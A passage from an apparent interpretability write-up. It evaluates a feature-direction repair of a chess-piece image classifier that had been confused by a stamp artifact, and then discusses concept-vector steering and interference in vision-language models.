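After the repair, the network recognised 50 percent of the stamped bishops, 72 percent of the knights and 73 percent of the rooks. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly overall, but on clean rooks it fell from 92 to 82 percent.

Like the filter w, nine of the ten random directions gave no improvement, while the tenth gained 15 points. The group apparently reused the step size k computed for the signal vector. The same k along w changes the detector's reading by a different amount, so the comparison would be cleaner if each direction had its own k, chosen to bring the reading down to the same level.

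The test set was also small, with only about 63 of the 210 images. The gain of 31 percentage points is therefore about 20 images, and one random direction achieved half of it by chance. The improvement agrees with the larger experiments by Pahde and colleagues, who fine-tuned their networks to ignore an artifact, but 65 percent is still far below the 93 percent on clean images.

Two things might explain the gap. If the detector outputs 0.8 for a stamped patch, the formula removes only 80 percent of the excess. The feature map is also just 2 by 2, so neighbouring patches may carry traces of the stamp that are too weak for the detector to find. Two easy changes to try would be replacing m with 0 or 1, or applying the edit to all four patches of any image with a stamp.

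### Interventions on larger models

All of these edits act on classifiers whose final steps are simple. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce a text answer, are a harder case because the features pass through many more layers before the model answers. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) compared ways of extracting concept vectors from three open-weight model families, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma. Intervening with these vectors reliably steered the models on both simplified and natural images, and could make a model treat a red flower as blue.

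A changed answer about the flower's color is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction than a shift just below a linear layer, because the change has to persist through the rest of the model's computation. If the edit changes only color, answers about the flower's shape and about other objects in the picture should stay the same.

Savietto and colleagues also found that the overlap between concept vectors correlates strongly with particular mistakes in scenes with several objects, such as reporting things that aren't there. Interference could explain this pattern. If the vectors for two concepts overlap, adding one to the features also raises the reading for the other, and a model could then treat a strong trace of one concept as a weak presence of the other. The correlation doesn't establish that interference is the cause, but if it is, removing the shared component from the features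 should make those mistakes less common.
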